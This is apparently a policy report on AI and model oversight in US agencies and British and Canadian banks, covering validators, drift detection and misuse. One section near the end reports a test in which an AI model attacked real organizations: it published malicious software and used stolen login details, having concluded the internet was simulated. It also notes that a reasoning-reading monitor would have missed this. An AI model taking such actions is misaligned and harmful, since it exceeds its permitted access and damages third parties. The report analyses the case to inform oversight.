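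Chief AI officers in companies often report directly to the chief executive or the board. In IBM's earlier survey, 57% did, according to Mecalux's *26% of organisations already have a Chief AI Officer (CAIO)*. Gartner found that more chief data officers were reporting to the chief executive than before. Agriculture's joint chief, by contrast, works in the chief information officer's office. A senior executive can stop a bad project more easily, but is also harder to challenge. A validator several levels down who thinks a model is unsafe may have to contradict someone who talks to the chief executive every week.

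These executives have strong reasons to get AI into use. Gartner predicts that by 2027, three-quarters of the data chiefs whose companies don't see them as essential to AI success will lose their place in top management. In a survey by Deloitte (2026), 78% of data and analytics chiefs said AI had increased their decision-making power. Auto Remarketing's *Deloitte survey highlights growing impact of chief data and analytics officer* explains that the survey covered only 100 executives, all at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Deloitte also sells advice to companies like these. Still, an executive whose rank depends on AI succeeding is in much the same position as the official in the earlier example, who was praised for cataloging but not for monitoring.

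### Following one model through the three lines

Banks usually divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines. The business takes risks and answers for them, the risk function sets limits and challenges the business, and internal audit checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. An executive whose office builds models normally counts as part of the business, even if that office serves the whole bank.

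Suppose a bank wants a model that holds suspicious card payments until the customer confirms them. British and Canadian regulators describe the roles involved in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, and OSFI's *Guideline E-23*. (The Prudential Regulation Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and OSFI is Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions.) A bank that followed them might proceed like this:

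1. The card payments team, which will own the model, writes down its purpose, the payments it will cover and what happens to a flagged payment.
2. The data and AI office collects past payments, builds the model, tests it and records its limitations.
3. The bank enters the model in its inventory with a provisional risk rating, which determines how thorough the review must be.
4. Validators in the risk function, who had no part in building the model, examine its design, data and results. They find that the developers used only payments made at home, and that the model wrongly holds many payments by customers who are traveling.
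5. A model risk committee reads the validators' report and approves the model for domestic payments only.
6. The payments team monitors the model after launch, and the validators judge whether that monitoring is adequate.
7. Internal audit later checks whether the validators had the skill and standing to object, and whether the bank followed its own procedures.

The data and AI chief and the head of model risk meet at the committee, where the validators do not make the final decision. OSFI lets a bank approve a model with known weaknesses if safeguards compensate for them, or if the people involved justify using it anyway. A committee full of executives who want to launch the model could accept a weak justification, much as a benefits manager can sign off on a risk under OMB's rules.

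### Britain's SS1/23 and Canada's Guideline E-23

SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) web page, it covers banks, building societies and certain investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Each firm must make at least one named senior manager accountable for managing model risk and record this in the manager's statement of responsibilities. The manager should be the most senior person responsible for the risks that models create. The duties may include ensuring that validation is independent, that reviewers can challenge developers effectively, and that the work has enough staff and money.

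The regulator does not require this to be the manager's only job. It is stricter about validators, who should not help develop a model or have a stake in its approval. Firms can keep validators impartial by giving them separate reporting lines or by having an independent party review the test results. So in Britain, as in the United States, regulators worry more about whether validators are free to reject a model than about how many posts an executive holds.

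Data quality is one of eight subjects that a bank's model policies must cover. The others include testing, validation, monitoring, approval and ways to restrict a model's use. Model users are separately accountable for using a model only for its intended purpose. In the benefits example, the managers who began rejecting flagged claims would therefore be answerable for the misuse.

SS1/23 also counts methods with qualitative output as models, so it can plausibly cover an assistant that writes summaries. US regulators left generative AI out of their guidance when they loosened it in April 2026. The same month, British regulators changed one paragraph of SS1/23 to clarify that its expectations are not conditions for permission to use a capital model (Prudential Regulation Authority, *Appendices to LIAF01/26*, 2026).

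OSFI published Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions in Canada, including insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI. OSFI makes senior management responsible as a group and does not ask for one named executive. But it requires a review that is independent of development, and it lists events that should prompt a new review, including drift and significant changes in the data. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well it works.

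An agency with one official for data and AI differs from both:

| | British bank | Canadian bank from May 2027 | Agency with a joint chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for model risk overall | A named senior manager | Senior management | The joint chief |
| Who reviews a model | Staff with no role in development and no stake in approval | Staff or outsiders independent of development | For high-impact AI, an employee who did not help develop it |
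| Who approves it | A designated committee or individual | A designated unit, individual or committee | For high-impact AI, an official at the "lowest appropriate level" |
| Who checks the reviewers | Internal audit and the regulator | The regulator, among others | Inspectors general and GAO, now and then |

The agency already has a named official, so copying SS1/23's requirement to name one would change little. The agency lacks reviewers with guaranteed expertise and someone who regularly checks those reviewers. OMB also asks every AI chief to champion AI, while SS1/23 gives the British manager no duty to promote models.

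Naming someone accountable for AI doesn't always concentrate responsibility. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, 84% had a person accountable for their approach to AI, but most named three or more accountable people or bodies, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). The survey included many firms outside the scope of SS1/23.

Organizations may have to rely more on accountability as AI systems act with less supervision. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested in May 2026 that keeping overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop. This approach would suit an agency like Agriculture, where an official called human review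 "untenable". But making a manager accountable does not replace human review if customers have to point out errors that a reviewer would have caught.

### Who checks models outside finance

Most companies outside finance face no general requirement to have someone independent validate their models, though some products, such as medical devices, have their own regulators. A retailer's data and AI chief can build a model that screens job applicants, test it and report the results to the board without anyone else examining the model.

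There is little good evidence on how often that happens. In a poll for Dataiku, which sells a data analytics platform, 95% of chief information officers said they briefed their governance boards on AI performance, according to ABA Journal's *Company execs who don't deliver on AI may face job risks*. But "performance" could mean money saved, and the person giving the briefing may also run the systems. In the same poll, 74% thought their jobs would be at risk if AI did not produce measurable gains, which gives them a reason to leave unfavorable error rates out of their briefings.

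BriefGlance's *CDAO Influence Surges as AI Adoption Demands Data Leadership* reports that only 19% of the data chiefs in Deloitte's survey said their organizations had robust data privacy and guardrail tools. This result is poor, even though the work is close to a data chief's own field. But the question was about tools, and a company with weak tools could still have good testers.

Some companies may get a second opinion from other technology executives. Deloitte's *Future of tech leadership* found that 71% of organizations had at least five technology leaders in top management. A security chief might well object to an AI agent with too many permissions. But each executive can also assume that another has checked the model, and validation may not be part of anyone's job.

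### What went wrong at banks with validators

British banks show why independent validation is not enough. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that supervisors met 21 firms in October 2025 to discuss AI under the model risk expectations in SS1/23. Those expectations had applied for 17 months, so the banks among the firms should already have had independent validation. The regulator's slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe several problems that a validator should catch or could easily make worse.

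Some inventories contradicted the banks' own policies. For example, a policy might say that every AI model is at least medium complexity, while the inventory lists AI models as low. The rating determines how closely validators examine a model, so even an excellent validation team could barely examine a dangerous one because someone entered the wrong rating.

Validators' own tools can also mislead them. Banks commonly use software that estimates how much each input contributes to a model's predictions, but the popular methods assume that the inputs are unrelated, which is seldom true of real data. Income and postcode tend to go together, for example, so a tool might attribute an effect of postcode to income, and the validator might wrongly conclude that the model ignores where people live. In an example in the slides, some combinations of model and tool ranked an input among the ten most important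 when it was really 46th.

The regulator also warned that developers often test models on clean data before deploying them in messier or hostile conditions. Splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't solve this, because both come from the same unrepresentative sample. The card payments model would pass such a test if all the data came from customers at home.

Monitoring was too infrequent, and the regulator thought that even six-month intervals might be too long for a model that recalibrates itself. For example, if a fraud model catches 60% of fraud and loses two percentage points at each monthly recalibration, it will catch only 48% by the next six-month check, even though no single change looks serious. The regulator recommended tracking the cumulative effect of small changes and keeping a fallback model ready, with a way to switch off the original in extreme cases.

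The slides do not show how many banks had each problem or whether any customers were harmed. But heads of model risk described similar gaps that month at a discussion among 10 banks and building societies hosted by Oliver Wyman (2025). They had found weaknesses in their inventories, monitoring and validation of AI. Oliver Wyman, a consulting firm, could profit from fixing such gaps, but the people who described them were responsible for the work.

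This evidence counts against the claim that an independent checker is enough to make a joint data and AI post safe. It does not show that joint posts caused the failures, because neither the regulator nor Oliver Wyman compared banks with and without joint chiefs. An unskilled or badly informed validator would probably miss the same faults at either kind of bank.

### More AI than validators can review

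Generative AI makes models harder to check, and large banks have responded differently. Of 13 banks canvassed by Risk.net, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validate large language models by default, according to a summary on Risk.net's *Risk Management* page. The others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decide based on the level of risk. The underlying article, Xiao (2026), *The do-it-all machine*, appeared four days before US regulators excluded generative AI from their revised guidance, so some of these banks may have changed their approach since.

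Banks may not be able to validate everything, even if doing so sounds safer. Risk.net describes banks facing hundreds or thousands of new applications. Suppose a bank has 20 validators who can each complete six full reviews a year. Together they could review 120 applications a year, so 600 new ones would take five years, and vendors would have replaced many of the underlying models by then. The flexible approach at Citi and JP Morgan is therefore sensible if the risk ratings are right.

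A joint post could do harm here even with an independent checker. The team that owns or builds a model usually supplies much of the information behind its rating. Under SS1/23, validators should reassess the rating, but they can do so only for models that reach them. A joint chief whose office describes both the model and its data has more influence over how much scrutiny the office receives than an AI chief who relies on someone else for the data description. I know of no bank where this has been shown to happen, but the mismatched inventories suggest that it could.

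The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three discussions the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said that validators could no longer rely on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, because the newest systems are too complex. Risk functions were cautious about AI, partly because they lacked people with the right skills. This caution could delay launches, and participants disagreed about whether it was excessive. Firms that want to launch AI sooner have an interest in calling traditional validation outdated, but the skills shortage is believable, and agencies have it too.

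Validators have even less information to work with when a vendor owns the model. About 100 firms described their own practices in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Vendors supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' assurances, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

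Under SS1/23, banks should validate their own use of a vendor's model and compare its output with actual outcomes. Several participants in the Bank of England's discussions similarly wanted more testing and monitoring of whole AI systems and firmer limits on what those systems can do. Agencies could adopt this approach more easily than traditional validation, for example by checking a monthly sample of AI-written summaries. A joint data and AI office could supply the original files, as long as someone outside that office chose the sample and could act on the errors.

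## Drift, misuse and misbehavior compared across the cases

Data chiefs who take on AI already have written duties, which cover some model failures much better than others. The table compares how four documents address poor training data, drift, misuse and misbehavior. Only the data chief's statute and M-25-21 bind federal agencies. SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework are nonbinding and concern banks, but they indicate what a fuller set of checks would include.

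| Risk | Chief data officer's statute | M-25-21 | SR 26-2 | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor training data | Yes, for the agency's own data: lifecycle management and data standards | Yes, for high-impact AI: data quality in the impact assessment | Yes: checks of data quality and relevance | Yes: data governance |
| Drift | Partly: data management may reveal changed inputs | Yes, for high-impact AI: monitoring after deployment | Yes: outcomes analysis and monitoring | Partly: performance monitoring, mainly of generative and agentic AI |
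| Misuse | No | Partly: reassessment after a change of purpose, for high-impact AI | Yes: further analysis of new uses | Yes: documented limits on use |
| Misbehavior | No | Partly: human oversight and fail-safes, for high-impact AI | Partly: leaves out generative and agentic AI | Yes: limits on a system's actions, and plans to contain failures |

Several of these cells are open to dispute. The U.S. Code makes the data chief responsible for the agency's data, which covers a fraud model trained on the agency's own claims but not a language model the agency buys, because the vendor holds the training data. M-25-21 narrows this gap slightly by encouraging agencies to document, where practicable, the origin of the data behind AI they buy.

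The data chief coordinates with the officials who use data and can attach conditions to access, so a data office could argue that its statute addresses misuse. But those conditions only help when a new use requires new data, and managers who start rejecting every flagged claim already have all the data they need.

M-25-21 is ambiguous on misuse. The impact assessment must cover what reassessment will follow a "significant modification" to the underlying system, and the definition of that term includes a major change in the context, scope or purpose of use. The definition favors requiring a reassessment after such a change in use, but an agency that wanted to avoid one could argue that nobody had modified the system itself.

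On misbehavior, M-25-21 has no item about a model that exceeds its permissions. It does require monitoring that can detect "unforeseen circumstances", which plausibly includes an agent altering records it was only supposed to read. But that requirement applies only to high-impact AI, and an agent that tidies internal files may never be classified as high-impact.

The Federal Reserve leaves generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, but a validator who followed it would still catch a credit model that produced absurd scores. For AI agents, the critical article in American Banker argues that records management, procurement, legal, audit, risk and compliance staff must all update their assumptions. It also challenges banks to name the person accountable for the continuing performance of each agent in a critical process. An agency with a joint data and AI chief could name that person at once,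 but this would be of little use if the chief had never seen an agent's error rate.

The OCC's framework, which is mainly for generative and agentic systems, has the opposite gap on drift, so banks need both documents to cover the last three rows properly.

### What data controls catch

Data governance prevents some failures that a model specialist could easily overlook.

Leakage occurs when test cases end up in the training data. Suppose a fraud model catches 60% of the fraud in claims it has never seen. The agency tests it on 1,000 fraudulent claims, but 300 of them were also in the training data. The model flags all 300 of those and 60% of the other 700, for a total of 720, so the agency will believe it catches 72% of fraud. A data team could find the problem by comparing claim numbers in the two files. Because of this risk, the Executive Office of the President recommends that agencies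 check whether vendors have trained their systems on the test data.

Data controls also catch unrepresentative samples. If a third of claimants file on paper and the training data contain only online claims, someone who knows how the agency stores its records will probably notice, while a contractor who receives one tidy file may not.

Data chiefs are also well suited to protecting privacy. Under the law, they should know how to remove identifying details from confidential records. They can keep diagnoses out of a training set, which is much easier than removing them from a finished model.

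Records of where data came from matter for accuracy as well as lawfulness. If an agency inherits 20,000 claims labeled "fraud" and nobody knows who labeled them, a validator can't tell whether the label means that a court found fraud or that a caseworker suspected it.

Combining the data and AI roles may be most useful for validation. To compare a model's scores with what really happened, someone has to link each score to a result that may arrive months later. That requires the claim number, the date, the model version, the caseworker's decision and the investigator's finding, usually from several systems. A joint data and AI chief can require compatible records across those systems, while an AI chief with no authority over data might have to negotiate with each system's owner.

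These controls still leave a lot out. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats data quality, including completeness, freshness and consistency, as separate from drift.

### Drift that data checks miss

Statisticians write a model's inputs as X and the outcome as Y. For the fraud model, a change in the inputs is a change in P(X), the mix of claims. A change in how the inputs relate to the outcome is a change in P(Y | X), the chance of fraud given the answers on the claim form.

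Banks often check for changed inputs with the population stability index. An analyst sorts the values of an input into bins and adds up, over all the bins,

(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*),

where *a* is the bin's current share of cases, *e* is its original share and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if nothing has changed. The usual rule of thumb, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, is that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one.

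Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year, and 2% of them are fraudulent. Its model used to treat a recently opened bank account as a warning sign, and fraudsters have learned to use old accounts. Meanwhile, honest claimants have been switching from paper to online forms.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of fraud caught | 80% | 40% |
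| Frauds caught | 1,600 | 800 |
| Frauds missed | 400 | 1,200 |
| Online and paper claims | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% |

The index for the type of form is 0.10 × ln(0.60/0.50) − 0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50), or about 0.04. That is well below 0.1, so the data team reports a stable population. The number of missed frauds triples, but the other data checks also pass because no field is missing, no value is out of range and every record has a known origin.

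Checking the age of bank accounts instead would not have helped the team much, because so few claims are fraudulent. Suppose half of all claims used to come from new accounts, and all 2,000 fraudsters moved from new accounts to old ones. The share of claims from new accounts would fall from 50% to 48%, and the index would be less than 0.002. Even if all the fraudsters moved into a category that used to hold only 0.5% of claims, the index would be about 0.03.

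A formal significance test would detect smaller changes, but it would probably be too sensitive. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men is 50% in one sample of 100,000 customers and 50.5% in another, and a standard test finds the difference statistically significant. A data team that ran such tests on every input would get constant alarms, mostly about harmless changes.

The index can also raise false alarms. If an agency closed its counters and the share of online claims rose from 50% to 75%, the index would be about 0.27, which counts as a substantial change, but the model might be as accurate as before. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring practice, notes that checks on the distribution of data don't require outcome data, but that the shifts they detect may not affect performance. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), another review,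 adds that a changed relation between inputs and outcomes usually does harm performance and is hard to detect.

The cut-offs are also less precise than they look. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) describes a simulated change that should score about 0.25, but the index came out below that in 27.5% of the simulated data sets.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives some idea of how well input checks work. The experiment used about 590,000 real online purchases, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days, introduced artificial drift into the later months, and monitored for it without looking at which purchases were fraudulent. The checks covered the inputs and the model's scores and confidence. They detected changed inputs in every period, including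 when the relation between inputs and fraud also changed, but they never detected a change in that relation alone.

That last result was inevitable because Solozobov held the inputs constant, which left nothing for an input check to find. We can't infer from it how often real drift takes this form. But fraudsters have a reason to make their claims look ordinary, so this kind of drift is probably more common in fraud detection than in predicting when an engine needs repair, for example.

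The obvious remedy is to compare the model's output with what investigators find, but this takes time. If investigations last six months, the model in the example would miss about 400 more frauds than it used to by the time the agency had complete results for the first claims. In the meantime, Solozobov suggests watching other signals, such as complaints, manual reviews and how often staff override the model. Solozobov rates these as moderately good at revealing a changed relation, based on judgment rather than measurement. When the signals disagree, an agency could speed up the investigation of a sample of recent claims.

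A joint data and AI office can do all of this, but little of it is ordinary data work. The complaints and overrides come from the benefits program, and someone has to persuade investigators to put the sample first.

### Why a new use needs a new check

The same model can be good enough for one purpose and far too inaccurate for another. Suppose that, before any drift, the fraud model flags 4,000 claims a year, including 1,600 of the 2,000 frauds. The other 2,400 flagged claims are honest, so a flag is correct 40% of the time.

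If a flag leads to a second look, 2,400 honest claimants wait a few extra days, but if managers reject flagged claims outright, those claimants lose their benefits unless they appeal. In both cases, the agency is legally allowed to use the data, the model works as its developers intended, and the stability index is zero for every input.

A rough calculation shows how different the two uses are. Suppose that rejecting an honest claim is ten times as bad as paying a fraudulent one. Rejection is then justified only if the chance of fraud is above about 91%. Suppose also that a second look always reveals the truth and costs a twentieth as much as paying a fraudulent claim. A second look is then worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above 5%. An estimate of 40% from the model easily justifies a second look but falls far short of justifying a rejection.

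People could reasonably disagree about these weights, but the question wouldn't come up in a data review. To judge them, a reviewer has to know what staff do with a flag and what happens to the claimant next.

Data checks are more helpful when the new use involves different people. If another program borrowed the model for disability claims, claimants' ages and work histories would probably differ enough to push the stability index well above 0.25. Someone would still have to run the comparison before the program started using the model.

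Different controls are useful when staff change what they do with the output. One is the written limits on use in the OCC's framework, which a bank may document again after a material change, according to Morrison Foerster. An agency could also design the software to require caseworkers to enter a reason for each rejection.

It could then calculate the share of flagged claims that staff rejected within a minute or two of opening them. If that share rose from 2% to 60%, the managers would have changed the model's purpose, whether or not they had told anyone. A data office could easily calculate this from records it already holds, but it would have to think to do so, and the AI chief would need enough authority to make the managers stop.

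### A model that attacked real systems during a test

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how AI models attacked real organizations during tests that were supposed to be simulations. In the incident that later worried Anthropic most, its model Claude Mythos 5 had to find a piece of hidden information on a fictional company's network. It was told it had no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake it did.

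The model published malicious software in a public repository, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. Early in its written reasoning, the model noted that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then concluded that everything it saw was part of the simulation.

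Anthropic at first regarded this as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the model. After further experiments, it called the behavior misaligned in September 2026. Researchers reran the model from various points in the test with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

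It is hard to find a data control that would have registered any of this:

- A quality check on the inputs would have found nothing wrong. The one false input was the statement that there was no internet access, and an engineer would have had to test the connection to discover that.
- Access controls on Anthropic's own data would have reported no breach, because the tests ran on separate machines with no route to customer data or sensitive internal systems.
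- Records of the training data did not provide an explanation. Anthropic looked through its training data for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no definitive cause.

Of the usual data management practices, keeping logs comes closest to catching misbehavior. Anthropic had kept transcripts of its tests, and its staff found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 of them after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. Keeping such records is part of good data governance, and without them Anthropic might never have known about the incidents. But the earliest incident in the July report dated from April, so some of the transcripts had been in storage for months. Finding the incidents required someone to search the transcripts for bad behavior, which is a different task from checking that they were complete.

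Better isolation from the internet would have prevented the attack, and clearer instructions about which systems were in bounds might have. In later trials, Anthropic's new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as simulated. So even an office that takes misbehavior seriously can choose a check that fails to detect it.

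Chief information officers routinely handle network isolation and permissions, so an AI chief from a technology office would probably have been better placed to deal with this type of failure than one from a data office.

The incident is an extreme case because the model was instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic found no sign that the model had goals beyond its task, and thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it has asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate.

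Anthropic tried to recreate the situation, and in one simulated version Claude Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An agency that replaced one model with another could therefore greatly change the risk of misbehavior without changing any records in its data catalog.

### The four causes in each case

The next table rates how far each of four possible causes could explain weak model oversight in the main cases. The ratings are judgments based on public evidence, and several could change if agencies published their test results. The table omits the personnel office because, before its posts separated, it used too little AI for a useful comparison.

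| Case | Who runs AI | Too little time | Too little expertise | Focus on data | Lack of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Data chief | Likely | Unclear | Possible | Possible |
| State | Data chief | Little sign | Little sign | Little sign | Possible |
| Pentagon | Data chief | Possible | Unclear since 2025 | Unlikely | Likely |
| Veterans Affairs | Technology office | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
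| Homeland Security | Information chief until August 2026 | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| British banks with validators | Varies | Likely | Likely | Little sign | Unlikely |

State's row depends heavily on one well-funded chatbot. The department may have tested its other systems less carefully.

#### Time

A shortage of time or staff is the most common explanation, and it probably harms drift detection most, because that work never ends. In *Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says*, Bordoloi (2026) reports a warning from Bill English, who runs both information technology and AI for the inspector general of the General Services Administration, that annual assessments are no longer enough for AI systems that can change significantly within weeks or months. If an agency has 20 such systems, moving from yearly to monthly checks means 240 checks a year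 instead of 20.

English holds two posts and still recognized the problem, so a second post doesn't necessarily narrow an official's view. English also wanted senior leaders and ordinary employees to share the work of managing AI risk rather than leave it to the security team. That would help a chief who holds two posts, provided the other offices had time for the work.

Lack of time is also the most convenient excuse, because it makes nobody involved look bad. It explains less at the Pentagon, where the office's list of senior posts no longer included assurance despite a large budget.

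#### Expertise

Expertise matters most for misbehavior, where even specialists are still learning what to look for. Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. Because a leading developer can miss such a fault in its own model, an agency's failure to find one is weak evidence that its AI chief is unqualified.

Simpler checks, such as comparing AI-written summaries with the original files, are a better test of competence. If an agency hasn't done even these, a lack of technical skill is a poor explanation. Veterans Affairs had capable AI staff, according to its inspectors, but still had no way to track errors made by its chat tools.

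#### Focus on data

Comparing the rules gives the best reason to expect joint offices to focus on data. A data chief who did only what Congress wrote in 2019 would improve the training data, might notice changed inputs, and would do nothing about misuse or misbehavior. If these narrow legal duties were the main problem, joint offices should handle the data side of AI well and everything else badly.

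The cases don't fit that pattern well. Inspectors found weak data controls at the Pentagon's joint office and an unreliable AI inventory at Agriculture's. At Veterans Affairs, where no data chief ran AI, the main gaps were unsettled uses and untracked errors, which the pattern would predict for a data office. The evidence is patchy, though, because most inspectors checked policies, labels and security rather than models. They could have missed cases where a focus on data drew attention away from models, because they didn't examine the work on models.

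Monitoring reports from joint offices would be better evidence. If a report gave a stability index for every input but didn't say how often the model was wrong, that would suggest a focus on data. As far as the public record shows, no auditor has asked for such reports.

#### Independence

How independent oversight needs to be depends on the risk. A stability index comes out the same whoever calculates it, so a data chief who promotes AI can safely be in charge of detecting changes in a model's inputs. Detecting misuse requires more independence, because managers who give a model a new purpose are unlikely to report the change as a problem.

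Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems before the review begins. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. An agency might discover forgotten models or missing test results while preparing files for an inspector general.

But independence is not enough, as the gaps at British banks show. At Veterans Affairs, the more basic problem was that the people who coordinated health AI had no power to refuse a tool, and moving them to a separate office would not have changed that.
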